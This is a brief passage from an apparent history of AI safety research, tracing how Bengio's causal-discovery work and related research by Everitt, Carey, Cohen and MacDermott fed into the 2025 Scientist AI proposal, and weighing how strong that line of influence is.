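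Yoshua Bengio's plan for a Scientist AI draws partly on his causal research. His laboratory had earlier trained neural networks to propose many possible causal graphs for a dataset, proposing the more probable graphs more often, and the Scientist AI is meant to propose theories in a similar way. The plan does not depend on his 2019 idea of identifying causes by how quickly a model adapts. Because the Scientist AI would answer questions, it would also have to deal with self-fulfilling predictions, which Everitt and colleagues modelled in 2019.

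Bengio's co-authors on the 2025 proposal included people who knew that work, such as Michael Cohen, whom Carey and colleagues had thanked for comments, and Matt MacDermott, who had written with Everitt about how to recognise an agent in a causal model. A common influence therefore explains safety research in the 2020s better than it explains its beginnings. The evidence for this is only moderately strong, because it rests on a few prominent people and because Bengio turned to safety more because of the rapid progress of language models than because of causality.
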